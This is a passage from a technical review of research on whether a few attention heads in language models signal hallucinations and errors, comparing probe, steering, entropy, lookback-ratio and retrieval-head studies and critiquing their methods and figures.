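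Attention has much less influence with these settings. In the four-token example, the fall in attention from 0.6 to 0.1 cut the third token's confidence by 56%. With α = 0.9, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a steady entropy of 1, the same fall cuts confidence by only 5%. A rise in entropy from 1 to about 1.6 would reduce confidence by a similar amount.

The gain in performance is also small. Averaged over Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, RAUQ reached a mean PRR of 0.379, compared with 0.365 for average token entropy, which doesn't use attention. On summaries, the original Attention Score beat RAUQ on both models (0.230 to 0.150 and 0.321 to 0.196), even though it uses every head in its layer and includes the prompt.

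## Do other ways of reading heads also single out a few?

RAUQ uses only attention to the previous token, and it picks heads without checking which answers are correct. Four other teams measured heads differently or used labelled answers to compare them. All four found that heads differ greatly in how much they reveal about errors, but the teams' choices of how many to use ranged from about 5% of the heads to all of them.

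### Probes on each head's output

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, studied head outputs instead of attention weights. They took 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, which lists true and false answers to each question, and ran them through LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta with 1,024 heads. They recorded every head's output at the last token of each pair and trained a separate linear probe for each head on four-fifths of the pairs. A linear probe predicts whether the answer is true from a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in the head's output, using weights learned in training.

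On the remaining pairs, many probes in every layer did no better than chance. The best one, on head 18 of layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time. A small portion of heads in each layer did noticeably better than the rest, and most of the information was in the early to middle layers.

The model didn't write these answers, so the probes show whether a head's output differs between true and false statements that the model reads. This is slightly different from showing whether the output changes when the model makes a mistake itself.

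On this task, a single probe on the outputs of all 1,024 heads was right 84.4% of the time, only 1.1 percentage points more than a probe on the best head alone. Overfitting could have limited the combined probe's accuracy, since it had 131,072 inputs and fewer than 5,000 training examples, but compressing the inputs made little difference. The other heads may also largely duplicate the information in the best one.

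Some of the heads whose probes scored at chance may also carry information that a linear probe can't extract. Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and averaged each head's output over several tokens instead of using only the last. In Llama-2 7B, they found truthfulness "much more diffused" over the heads than linear probes suggest. The difference was largest in the first six layers.

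### Shifting the selected heads

Li and colleagues then tried to make the model more truthful by changing head outputs as it generated text. They chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, 4.7% of the total. For each head, they subtracted its average output for false answers from its average output for true ones to get a direction from false to true. At every token, they shifted the head's output in that direction by 15 times its standard deviation.

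The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model can avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment". LLaMA-7B's score rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. The score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

The choice of heads seemed to matter. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, shifting the selected heads gave a score of 42.3%, while shifting all heads gave 35.4%, with the strength of the shift tuned separately for each. The team chose 48 heads because that number worked best of the several they tried, so it is not a count of truthful heads.

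The experiment also gives little evidence about what causes errors in ordinary use. A push of 15 standard deviations takes a head far outside its normal range. It can show that a head is able to influence the answer, but the original mistake may have come from somewhere else.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated the experiment on Alpaca, comparing the 16 heads that had the best probes with 16 random sets of 16 heads. With the original kind of shift, the selected heads were clearly better. Wang and Veitch then trained the changes directly to make the model give true answers a higher probability relative to false ones. With these better changes, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training without any restriction on heads.

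Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched the results of unrestricted training, though none of the five had an accurate probe. The selected heads kept only a slight advantage at ranking answers from a fixed list.

So the advantage in the original experiment may have come from how the team calculated the shifts. If a head's outputs hardly differ between true and false answers, the difference between their averages is mostly noise, and shifting the outputs in that direction does little. A trained change can still push the model towards true answers through a head that carries little information about truth.

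Later studies also found a gap between reading a head and steering with it:

- *RealControlBench* (2026) applied the method of Li and colleagues to other kinds of behaviour. On one task, 650 heads classified the validation examples perfectly, so probe accuracy couldn't determine which 48 to shift. Shifting the chosen heads gave an accuracy of 0.0%.
- *ChainSearch* (2026) used a synthetic reasoning task and found that neither selected nor random heads consistently improved the answers.
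- *REAL* (2025) still shifted 48 heads but ranked them by a different method. The share of truthful answers from Llama-2 7B-Chat rose from 55% to 78%, so the heads with the best linear probes were probably not the best ones to shift.

The benefit also varied outside TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on the MMLU exam questions from 35.7% to 40.2% with shifts learned on TruthfulQA. When Hoscilowicz and colleagues applied the same method to Llama-2 7B, MMLU accuracy went from 38.5% to 38.6%.

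### Attention on the source text

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, looked for text that the supplied source doesn't support. They expected a model to attend less to the source, and more to its own words, when it makes something up. For each head and each step, they calculated a lookback ratio:

lookback ratio = C / (C + G)

C is the head's average attention weight per context token, where the context is the prompt, including its source text. G is the head's average attention weight per generated token. In the "Ottawa is in" example, C is 0.24 and G is (0.67 + 0.09)/2 = 0.38, so the ratio is 0.39. Averaging prevents a long source from getting a high ratio merely because it has more tokens.

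The team had Llama-2 7B-Chat write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages, and people agreed with its labels on 97% of the summaries and 94% of the answers they checked. The detector, Lookback Lens, averages each head's ratio over a passage and uses a weighted sum of the 1,024 averages, with learned weights, to estimate whether the passage is supported.

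To see how many heads the detector needed, the researchers ranked the heads by the size of their learned weights and trained new detectors on only the top ones. The table gives the AUROC for detectors trained on one task and tested on the other.

| Heads used | Questions to summaries | Summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| 100 with the largest weights | 0.828 | 0.811 |
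| 50 with the largest weights | 0.823 | 0.803 |
| 10 with the largest weights | 0.712 | 0.792 |
| 100 with the most positive weights | 0.754 | 0.744 |
| 100 with the most negative weights | 0.744 | 0.730 |

Chuang and colleagues conclude that the predictive power is not concentrated in a subset of heads, but the figures are more mixed. Ten heads, about 1% of the total, keep 91% of the full detector's advantage over guessing when tested on questions, but only 60% when tested on summaries. A hundred heads keep more than 90% in both cases, so about a tenth of the heads is nearly enough for detection. The experiment doesn't test whether those heads are also necessary, which depends on how well the other 924 would do without them.

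The last two rows show that heads can give opposite signals. More attention to the source counts as a sign of supported text if the head has a positive weight, and as a sign of hallucination if the weight is negative. A mixture of positive and negative heads did better than either group alone. The researchers conjecture that the positive heads tie the answer to the source while the negative ones keep it self-consistent, but they leave this for future work.

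A head may get a negative weight even if its own ratio hardly changes with hallucination, because a detector with many overlapping inputs can use one head to correct for another. The team plotted the ten most positive and ten most negative heads for one answer, in which the model had made up the phrase "and in Germany in the 14th century". The ratio fell in the positive heads, particularly the top one, and rose slightly in the negative ones. This fits the researchers' interpretation, but it is only one example.

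Chuang and colleagues also trained detectors on four layers at a time. Layers 13 to 16 reached 0.812 and 0.782 on the two tests, and layers 17 to 20 reached 0.808 and 0.782. No other group exceeded 0.756. Each group contains 128 heads, yet neither of the best two matched the 100 heads chosen from the whole model. The middle layers are the most useful, but some useful heads lie outside them.

### Previous-token attention in every head

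*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) is the closest check on the work of Vazhentsev and colleagues. It also measures previous-token attention, but it calculates the correlation with hallucination for heads throughout a model instead of plotting selected ones. Vazhentsev worked on both papers, so this is not a fully independent replication.

Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model with 1,024 heads, wrote biographies of well-known people. GPT-4o split these into separate claims and judged whether each was true. For each head, the researchers correlated the attention from a token to the one before it with whether the token belonged to a false claim. Most heads had a negligible correlation, but some had a moderate positive or negative one. As in the plots from Llama-3.1 8B, the strongest correlations were for attention to the immediately preceding token.

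Positive correlations mean that some heads attend more to the previous token in false claims. RAUQ can't use these heads properly, because higher attention always raises confidence in its formula.

A negligible correlation is weaker evidence that a head is uninformative than it may seem, because the labels cover whole claims. In "she won 20 Grammy Awards", every word is labeled as hallucinated even if only the number is wrong. Suppose 27% of tokens are in false claims, one in ten of those tokens is actually wrong, and a head's attention drops at all of the wrong tokens and nowhere else. Its correlation with the labels would be only −0.27. If its attention dropped at just half of the wrong tokens, and nowhere else, the correlation would be about −0.19.

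The team built a detector that uses attention from every head. They call it an "uncertainty head", but it is a separate small network, not an attention head. For each token, it takes as input every head's attention weights on the two preceding tokens and the highest token probabilities. It then combines this information across the text and scores each claim.

The researchers scored detectors by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of claims that are false. On new biographies, the scores were:

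| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| All heads' attention and token probabilities | 0.66 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.56 |
| Best method without training | 0.50 |
| Perplexity | 0.36 |
| Random guessing | 0.29 |

Lookback Lens also reads all the heads, so their number doesn't explain the new detector's lead. The new detector has a more powerful network and keeps the attention weights separate instead of reducing them to one ratio per head. The same kind of network scored 0.609 on validation data when given lookback ratios, compared with 0.642 when given separate weights and token probabilities. Adding the model's hidden states, which are the vectors in its residual stream, lowered the score to 0.589, probably because the detector overfitted.

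Shelmanov and colleagues trained detectors on the attention in single layers, each of which contains only 3% of the heads. Layers 14, 18 and 20 worked best, and the researchers describe detectors trained on a single middle layer as relatively strong. They didn't compare using all the heads with using a selected few, so their results don't show how much the weaker heads add.

### A ranking of 5,120 heads

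The largest model in this group is Llama-3.1 70B. Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, ranked its 5,120 heads while building a detector that also uses the model's judgment of its own answers. If the model judges its answer true, the answer and the judgment are both right or both wrong. If it judges the answer false, exactly one of them is right. The researchers trained one detector for answers and another for judgments, and penalized them when their predictions broke this rule.

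One version of the detector uses attention weights. It divides the text into the instruction, the question, the cue that introduces the answer, and the answer so far. For each head, it averages the attention weights on the tokens in each part, then scales the four averages to sum to 1. The questions came without source texts, so the labels concern factual errors. The labels came from text matching, a separate language model and GPT-4o-mini, and they agreed with human judgment on 96% of 800 sampled cases.

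The researchers then measured how much each head's values differed between correct and incorrect answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities of each value in the two groups. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

Mi and colleagues sorted the heads from highest to lowest divergence and plotted the running total. The curve rose sharply and then flattened, and the other three models they studied showed the same pattern. They conclude that a small subset of heads provides most of the signal for telling correct from incorrect answers, while the majority provide only weak signals. Their detector keeps the top heads that together make up 85% of the total divergence, which they report preserves its performance.

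The researchers don't state how many heads this leaves, but the detector's size allows an estimate. The attention version for answers has about 575,000 parameters. Given its layer sizes, that implies about 2,080 inputs, or about 520 heads at four inputs per head. The researchers did most of their detailed analyses on Llama-3.1 8B. If they also measured the detector's size on that model, the rule kept about half of its 1,024 heads, which is not a small subset. If they used the 70B model, it kept about a tenth.

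### Why the lower heads may still be useful

In a ranking like this, a few heads score high and many score low. The low-scoring heads may still be useful together, because weak signals can add up. Suppose one head has an AUROC of 0.76 and a hundred others have 0.53 each. If the heads' values follow bell curves of equal width, the strong head's divergence is 0.5 and each weak head's is 0.005, so the weak heads rank far lower. But if their errors are independent, a detector that combines all hundred also reaches 0.76. If all hundred instead carry exactly the same signal, combining them leaves the AUROC at 0.53, even though the ranking is the same.

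For the same reason, heads that account for 85% of the total divergence don't necessarily carry 85% of the information. Adding up the heads' divergences counts the same signal again each time another head repeats it. The sum can also leave out useful information. For example, one head might react both to errors and to the topic of the question, while another reacts only to the topic. The second head would have a divergence of zero, but a detector could use it to subtract the effect of topic from the first and so detect errors better.

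Chance alone can also produce a curve that rises sharply and then flattens. If no head differed between correct and incorrect answers, and each head's score were the square of a random number from a bell curve, the top 37% of heads would still make up 85% of the total. The real rankings surely contain more than noise, since the detectors work on new answers. But to tell which scores are higher than chance would produce, researchers would need to shuffle the correct and incorrect labels, recalculate the ranking, and see how high the scores get.

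### Where the studies agree and disagree

In every reading, some heads are more informative than others, and in most, the best heads are around the middle of the model. The number of heads used varies widely between readings.

| Study | Model | Heads used | Share of all heads | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vazhentsev and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | 13 per answer | 1.3% | 10–22, set in advance |
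| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 48 | 4.7% | Early to middle |
| Chuang and colleagues | Llama-2 7B-Chat | All, or 100 with a small loss | 100% or 9.8% | 13–20 |
| Shelmanov and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | All | 100% | 14, 18 and 20 |
| Mi and colleagues | Four models | Enough for 85% of the divergence | Perhaps 10% or 50% | Not reported |

These shares don't estimate the same thing, and none is a count of the heads that carry information about errors. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads because that number worked well for steering, 100 was the largest subset that Chuang and colleagues tested, and the 85% cutoff would produce a subset from almost any ranking. Van Dijk's attention entropy measure also suggests a signal spread over many heads.

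It's unclear whether the studies found the same heads, because nearly all of them used different models. Head 18 of layer 14 in LLaMA-7B has no particular relation to the head with the same number in Mistral 7B. Even within one model, which heads stand out depends on the measure. A small neural network detects information in heads where a linear probe detects little, and a head that is good for detecting falsehoods may be no better than a random one for steering. None of the four studies reports a score for head 25 in layer 29 of Llama-3.1 8B, where attention dropped at "falcon".

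## Does the signal disappear when the best heads are removed?

Van Dijk removed up to 50 heads from a detector's inputs, leaving the language model itself unchanged, and the detector worked about as well as before. If it had depended on a few special heads, it should have become clearly worse without them. Other studies suggest that a detector can do without the best heads because many heads carry much the same information about errors. The studies disagree, however, about whether attention becomes more or less concentrated when a model is wrong.

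### Removing up to 50 heads

For each head, van Dijk calculated how far the entropy of the attention weights, H, falls below its maximum. With T tokens to choose from, this gap equals the KL divergence of the weights from even attention, in which each token gets 1/T:

Σ p ln(p / (1/T)) = ln T + Σ p ln p = ln T − H

A high value means concentrated attention. Averaging the values over the answer's tokens gives one number per head, or 672 numbers for Llama-3.2 3B.

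The model answered 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, and van Dijk marked the answers by comparing their text with the accepted answers. A probe then learned to predict from the 672 numbers which answers were correct. The table shows the probe's AUROC after van Dijk removed the heads with the largest weights, or whole groups of layers.

| Removed from the probe's inputs | AUROC |
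|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.858 |
| Top 5 heads | 0.857 |
| Top 10 heads | 0.853 |
| Top 20 heads | 0.862 |
| Top 50 heads | 0.872 |
| Early layers | 0.849 |
| Middle layers | 0.844 |
| Late layers | 0.862 |

The probe worked without the top 50 heads, which are 7% of the total. Removing the middle layers reduced its performance the most, but it kept 96% of its advantage over guessing. Van Dijk concludes that many correlated heads encode the signal.

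The paper doesn't state whether van Dijk refitted the probe after each removal, but the rise in AUROC to 0.872 suggests that van Dijk did. Without refitting, the probe would lose its largest terms and its AUROC would almost certainly fall. A refitted probe can shift its weight to the remaining heads, so the test shows whether they can replace the missing ones.

That rise is weak evidence that the top heads were harmful. A probe with 672 inputs and about 1,600 training examples can overfit, and removing inputs may reduce overfitting. The AUROC for the same model and dataset also varies within the paper, from 0.835 in the main results to 0.858 before the removals and 0.871 in a comparison of prompt and answer tokens. A change of 0.014 is small next to these differences.

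The test also stops while 622 heads remain. Removing heads until the AUROC falls sharply would show how many the detector can work without, and removing random heads for comparison would show whether the top-ranked ones matter more than others.

Some of the shared signal may concern the question more than the answer. When van Dijk calculated the same measure over the prompt alone, the AUROC was still 0.767. Many heads could react to an obscure name or a confusing question, and models answer obscure questions wrong more often.

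### Why a short list of selected heads can mislead

Van Dijk's probe has an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of all the weights to the error that training minimizes. This pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the heads with non-zero weights are the "selected" ones. An L1 probe can give zero weight to an informative head if another head carries the same information.

If head B's signal is always 0.9 times head A's, a probe can make identical predictions with A alone, B alone or a mixture. The table compares the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights.

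| Heads used | Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| B alone | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.23 |

The L1 penalty is lowest with A alone, so the probe drops B. The L2 penalty is lowest with both heads at similar weights. Neither result measures how much information B carries, since B carries the same information as A in both cases. Real heads are only near-copies of each other, so small chance variations in the training data can determine which one an L1 probe keeps.

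If the probe is refitted after A is removed, it gives B a weight of 1.11 and makes the same predictions as before. Without refitting, the probe has no signal left and its AUROC falls to 0.5, so the missing detail about refitting matters.

The TriviaQA results fit this explanation. For Llama-3.2 3B, van Dijk's table of selected heads lists only two on this dataset. The probe selected head 18 of layer 13 with nine of ten random seeds, and head 14 of layer 8 with six. The probe still worked without 50 heads, so this short list does not mean that only two heads hold the signal.

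The same problem affects a study that reached the opposite conclusion. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) studied attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. For each head, they calculated the average attention each token receives from the tokens after it, and gave the highest of these averages to a probe. A probe with an L1 penalty kept only 1% to 4% of its inputs and performed about as well as one without the penalty. They describe the signal as relatively localized.

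Their result shows that a small share of the inputs is enough for detection, but the other inputs may also be informative. The researchers didn't test this by removing the selected inputs and retraining the probe. When they used SHAP, another method of estimating how much each input contributes, importance was spread over more inputs, though the highest-ranked ones largely overlapped with those from the first method.

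A small share of inputs can also come from a large share of heads. In this analysis, the probe for Llama-3.2 3B starts with 6,720 inputs, ten per head. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, it kept 204 of them, or 3%. If each came from a different head, the probe used 30% of the model's heads.

The number of inputs the probe keeps probably also depends on the amount of data. For the same model, the probe kept 38 and 58 inputs on the two datasets with fewer than 1,400 answers, and 204 and 228 on the two with more than 2,700. With more examples, the total prediction error grows while the penalty on each weight stays the same, so the probe is more likely to keep weakly predictive inputs.

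### Best, random and worst heads

Comparing heads with each other measures redundancy more directly. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each head's output at the last token of the prompt. The prompts contained true or false statements, so most of this evidence, like that of Li and colleagues, concerns statements a model reads rather than errors it makes.

Within a layer, the probes performed similarly. On the HaluEval2 dataset, the standard deviation of their AUROCs was 5% to 7% of the average in the three models tested. If the average was 0.80, for example, a typical head was within about 0.05 of it. However, the researchers calculated these AUROCs on the training data. A probe with 128 inputs can fit some noise, so even an uninformative head would score above 0.5, which makes the heads look more alike than they are.

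The correlations are stronger evidence. The probabilities from two heads in the same layer had an average correlation of 0.65 in Llama-2 7B, 0.74 in Llama-3.1 8B and 0.75 in Qwen2.5 7B. Some correlation is inevitable because all the probes predict the same labels. But if two probes made independent errors, their scores would have a correlation of only about 0.26 if each had an AUROC of 0.8, or about 0.45 if each had an AUROC of 0.9, assuming bell-curve scores and equal numbers of true and false statements. The measured correlations are higher, so the heads also tend to be wrong about the same statements.

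Guo and colleagues estimate that the 32 heads in a layer of Llama-3.1 8B carry only about 3.7 distinct patterns. This figure, called the effective rank, would be 32 if the heads' probabilities were all uncorrelated and 1 if they were identical.

They then tested how much the choice of heads matters for detection. They picked one head in every layer, averaged the probes' probabilities over all the layers and measured the AUROC on new statements. The results for Llama-3.1 8B were:

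| Heads used in each layer | HaluEval2 | TrueFalse | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.839 | 0.975 | 0.892 |
| Best five, averaged | 0.839 | 0.975 | 0.893 |
| One at random | 0.833 | 0.972 | 0.889 |
| Worst | 0.820 | 0.962 | 0.881 |

The best heads are not necessary for these detectors. Across three models and three datasets, random heads scored at most 0.007 below the best ones. The largest loss from using the worst heads was 0.037, for Llama-2 7B on TrueFalse.

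Choosing one head at random per layer still gives 32 heads in this model, so the test doesn't compare a single random head with the single best one. Averaging over layers can make up for weak choices, which helps reconcile the result with that of Li and colleagues, who found many heads at chance when they tested each probe alone.

The number of layers seems to matter more than the choice of heads within them. In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues compared the average over all layers with the single layer that performed best on the training data. The average did better in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.006 to 0.052.

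The ranking of heads is similarly flat in a model that answers questions about images. In *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations*, Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues (2025) scored a probe on each head by F1, which combines precision and recall, and kept the 58 heads that scored above 0.5. Their scores ranged from 0.501 to 0.537, with no clear gap between a leading group and the rest.

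### Averaging every head without training

If many heads react to errors in the same way, a detector might not need to select or weight them. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues tested this in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) with a method called HeadEntropy, which measures the spread of a head's attention as 1 − Σp². This is 0 when one token gets all the weight and approaches 1 when many tokens share it. The weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09 in the "Ottawa is in" example give 0.49, and the maximum for three tokens is 0.67.

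HeadEntropy averages this value over tokens and then over all heads. Based on a theory about how training shapes attention, the researchers decided in advance to treat more diffuse attention, on average, as a sign of a higher chance of error. The mean AUROC across five models and five datasets was 0.736, compared with 0.685 for Attention Score, the next best training-free method.

They also trained probes that gave each head its own weight. A probe beat the plain average by 0.141 on the dataset it was trained on, but by only 0.001 on a different dataset. So individual heads contain extra information, but the weights that extract it on one dataset add almost nothing on another.

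The overall average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | AUROC of the plain average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.821 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.815 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.800 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.733 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.536 |

The method is barely better than guessing on Llama-3.1 8B, yet a trained probe reached 0.879 on that model's TriviaQA answers. The heads therefore carry information that a plain average loses. This may be because errors raise the spread of some heads and lower that of others. If one head's spread rises by 0.05 and another's falls by 0.05, their average doesn't change, but a probe can subtract one from the other and detect a change of 0.10.

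### Why averaging hides the drop in previous-token attention

Averaging worked for HeadEntropy on most models, but Vazhentsev and colleagues found that it hid most of the drop in previous-token attention. The main reason is probably that the averaged quantities differ. Only a few heads give the previous token much weight, so the weights in the other heads have little room to fall. Any head, however, can spread its attention more widely or more narrowly. If hundreds of heads become slightly more diffuse, averaging preserves that shift and cancels some of the noise in individual heads.

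The two findings can therefore both be true of the same model. A wrong answer might come with a large drop in previous-token attention in one head and a slight change in entropy in hundreds. A plot would make that one head look special, but the entropy change would be too small to see in any single head.

The choice of quantity doesn't explain everything, though. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared the selected head with the average in Llama-3.1 8B, the same model in which HeadEntropy's average fails. Averaging may suit some models better than others. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that in models that process images, averaging the heads in each layer lowered the AUROC in every setting tested.

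Averaging across heads may hide a drop without losing the signal, since Hajji and colleagues found that the mean of all heads usually worked slightly better than the selected head. Selection also had mixed effects in tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues. Adding it to the Attention Score raised PRR from 0.020 to 0.154 on XSum, a set of news summaries, but lowered it from 0.117 to −0.043 on SamSum, a set of summaries of chat conversations.

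### Do errors come with diffuse or concentrated attention?

Ostmeier and colleagues associate errors with diffuse attention, while van Dijk associates them with extreme concentration. Van Dijk took the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of ln T − H within each answer. Incorrect answers tended to have higher values at all three, with the largest difference at the 99th. Binkowski and colleagues also link hallucination to concentration on attention sinks.

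The conflict doesn't affect how well the trained detectors work, because a probe learns each head's direction from labelled answers. But HeadEntropy's plain average and any explanation of what the heads are doing both depend on the correct direction.

Text length may be part of the answer, because ln T grows with the number of tokens. Suppose a head always gives half its attention to the first token and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. Doubling the text from 20 to 40 tokens has these effects:

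| Measure | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, H | 2.17 | 2.52 | More diffuse |
| HeadEntropy's measure, 1 − Σp² | 0.737 | 0.744 | More diffuse |
| Van Dijk's measure, ln T − H | 0.83 | 1.16 | More concentrated |

The head follows the same rule in both texts, but the two studies' measures would give opposite results for the change. If wrong answers tend to be longer, length alone could bias each study towards its own conclusion.

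Wrong answers tended to be longer in van Dijk's data. On TriviaQA, an incorrect answer from Llama-3.2 3B was longer than a correct one about 64% of the time. Van Dijk treats this as a weak correlation and a sign that length doesn't explain the results. Length can't explain all of them, since the probe's AUROC is well above the 0.64 that length alone would give, but it could still affect the direction of the gap between correct and incorrect answers.

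Length may also matter for HeadEntropy. The Qwen3 and Gemma-4 models averaged 154 to 519 tokens of reasoning before their answers, depending on the model and dataset, while Llama-3.1 8B wrote none. If models reason for longer on questions they get wrong, their attention can spread over more tokens. That would help explain why the plain average works on the reasoning models but fails on Llama, a question Ostmeier and colleagues leave open. They compare HeadEntropy with nine other methods, but not with text length.

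Both descriptions could also be correct, but for different tokens. HeadEntropy averages over tokens, while van Dijk's claim about concentration is based on the most extreme ones. In a wrong answer, attention could be more diffuse at most tokens and unusually concentrated at one or two. These peaks alone would be a poor basis for a detector, because the AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.795 when van Dijk used each head's highest value instead of its average.

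The peaks may also reflect the kind of word. Van Dijk found that attention was on average more concentrated at named entities, such as people and places, than at ordinary words. On TriviaQA, named entities made up 67% of the 1,445 words in the analysis and about 73% of the words in the top 1% for attention concentration. If incorrect answers contain more named entities than correct ones, they could have more peaks even if attention at named entities is equally concentrated in both.

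The signal may also have no general direction. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* reports that the link between hallucination and attention to the image reversed from one dataset to another. Binkowski and colleagues use a single probe in which a high value can count for or against an answer, depending on the head.

Researchers could separate these accounts by calculating both measures on the same answers from the same model, then comparing correct and incorrect answers at positions with equal T and similar kinds of words. With T fixed, ln T − H rises only when entropy falls, so length could no longer make attention look more concentrated. If either van Dijk's gap or HeadEntropy's disappeared, length or word type probably produced it. If both gaps remained, comparing the average with the 99th percentile in each head would show whether attention is diffuse at most tokens and sharp at a few, or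 whether it becomes sharper in some heads and more diffuse in others.

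## What do such heads do, and do they cause errors?

A head whose attention changes when a model is wrong probably helps predict the next token, since pretraining rewards that rather than flagging errors, and probably behaves differently when the information it uses is missing. Some heads attend to the previous token in almost any text, some copy from long documents, and some retrieve facts about a named subject. Interfering with the copying and retrieval heads changes what a model writes, but the evidence for the uncertainty-aware heads of Vazhentsev and colleagues is so far only correlational.

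### Previous-token heads

Elhage and colleagues described how a small transformer uses a previous-token head to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and, some pages later, "Mrs" again. In an early layer, the previous-token head attends from "Dalloway" to "Mrs" and adds information about "Mrs" to the vector for "Dalloway". In a later layer, a second head, which they call an induction head, uses this information to attend from the new "Mrs" to "Dalloway" and makes "Dalloway" more probable as the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads in larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

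In each layer, RAUQ selects the head with the highest average attention to the previous token, so it presumably picks a previous-token head wherever a layer has one. None of the studies described so far tests this. Researchers could run a simple test by giving the model random tokens and comparing the heads that still attend to the previous token with the ones RAUQ selects. A true previous-token head should keep its pattern on random tokens because that pattern depends more on position than on meaning.

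The LM-Polygraph code complicates this expectation because it uses the latest token's attention weight on itself. This would favour heads that attend to the current position, and a head that puts nearly all its weight on the previous token would score low.

Even in a true previous-token head, attention to the previous token can drop without that token becoming less relevant. Suppose a head gives the previous token a score of 2 and the only other token a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the other token's score rises to 2, both weights become 0.50, although the previous token's score hasn't changed.

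### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy information from long texts. They inserted a sentence into an unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked the model about that sentence. One inserted sentence recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as San Francisco's best activity.

By their definition, a head copies a token if it gives that token the most attention, the token is in the inserted sentence, and the model writes it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9. Over about 600 tests per model, only 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

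The researchers then masked the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, and every model scored below 50 on the retrieval test. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads reduced the F1 score of Mistral 7B Instruct by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another, while masking random heads made no significant difference.

A small group of heads can be necessary for a model to use a supplied text correctly. This is a stronger result than van Dijk's, which came from removing heads from a detector without changing the model. The retrieval heads are partly redundant. When Wu and colleagues masked only the strongest ones, models gave incomplete answers, such as mentioning the sandwich but not the park. Invented answers became common only after they masked more heads.

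Masking these heads is enough to produce errors, but ordinary errors could still begin elsewhere. When unmasked models invented an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, which often serves as an attention sink. The heads may have failed, or earlier layers may have given them a query that didn't match the inserted sentence. In other errors, the retrieval heads were active but copied from the wrong part of the text. A detector that recorded only whether these heads were copying would miss those errors.

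Retrieval heads also matter much less when the answer comes from the model's memory. Masking them hardly affected Mistral's results on three sets of exam, reasoning and mathematics questions when it answered directly. Masking lowered the results considerably when the model wrote out its reasoning first, probably because it then has to keep referring back to the question and its earlier steps. Retrieval heads are therefore a plausible source of unfaithful summaries, but a poor explanation for errors in facts recalled from training, such as a wrong birth year.

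### Heads that fetch a fact

Recalling a fact from training seems to involve different heads. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They describe three steps:

1. Feed-forward networks in the early layers add many facts about Beats Music to the vector for the last token of its name.
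2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. Heads in the upper layers attend from that last token to the company's name and extract "Apple".

To test the third step, the researchers set the attention scores between chosen tokens to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject's name in several neighbouring layers at once cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%.

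A few heads may be enough to extract any one fact, but different facts use different heads. Geva and colleagues found the link between subject and answer in the parameters of a single head in about 30% of the cases where GPT-2's attention layers extracted the answer. Over all the questions, these links were spread across 150 of the model's 1,200 heads.

The experiment covers only questions that the models answered correctly, and it blocked all the heads in a layer at once. It shows that correct answers depend on attention to the subject, but not that a lack of attention causes ordinary errors. The roles of attention and feed-forward layers in recall also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the subject's last token than feed-forward networks do.

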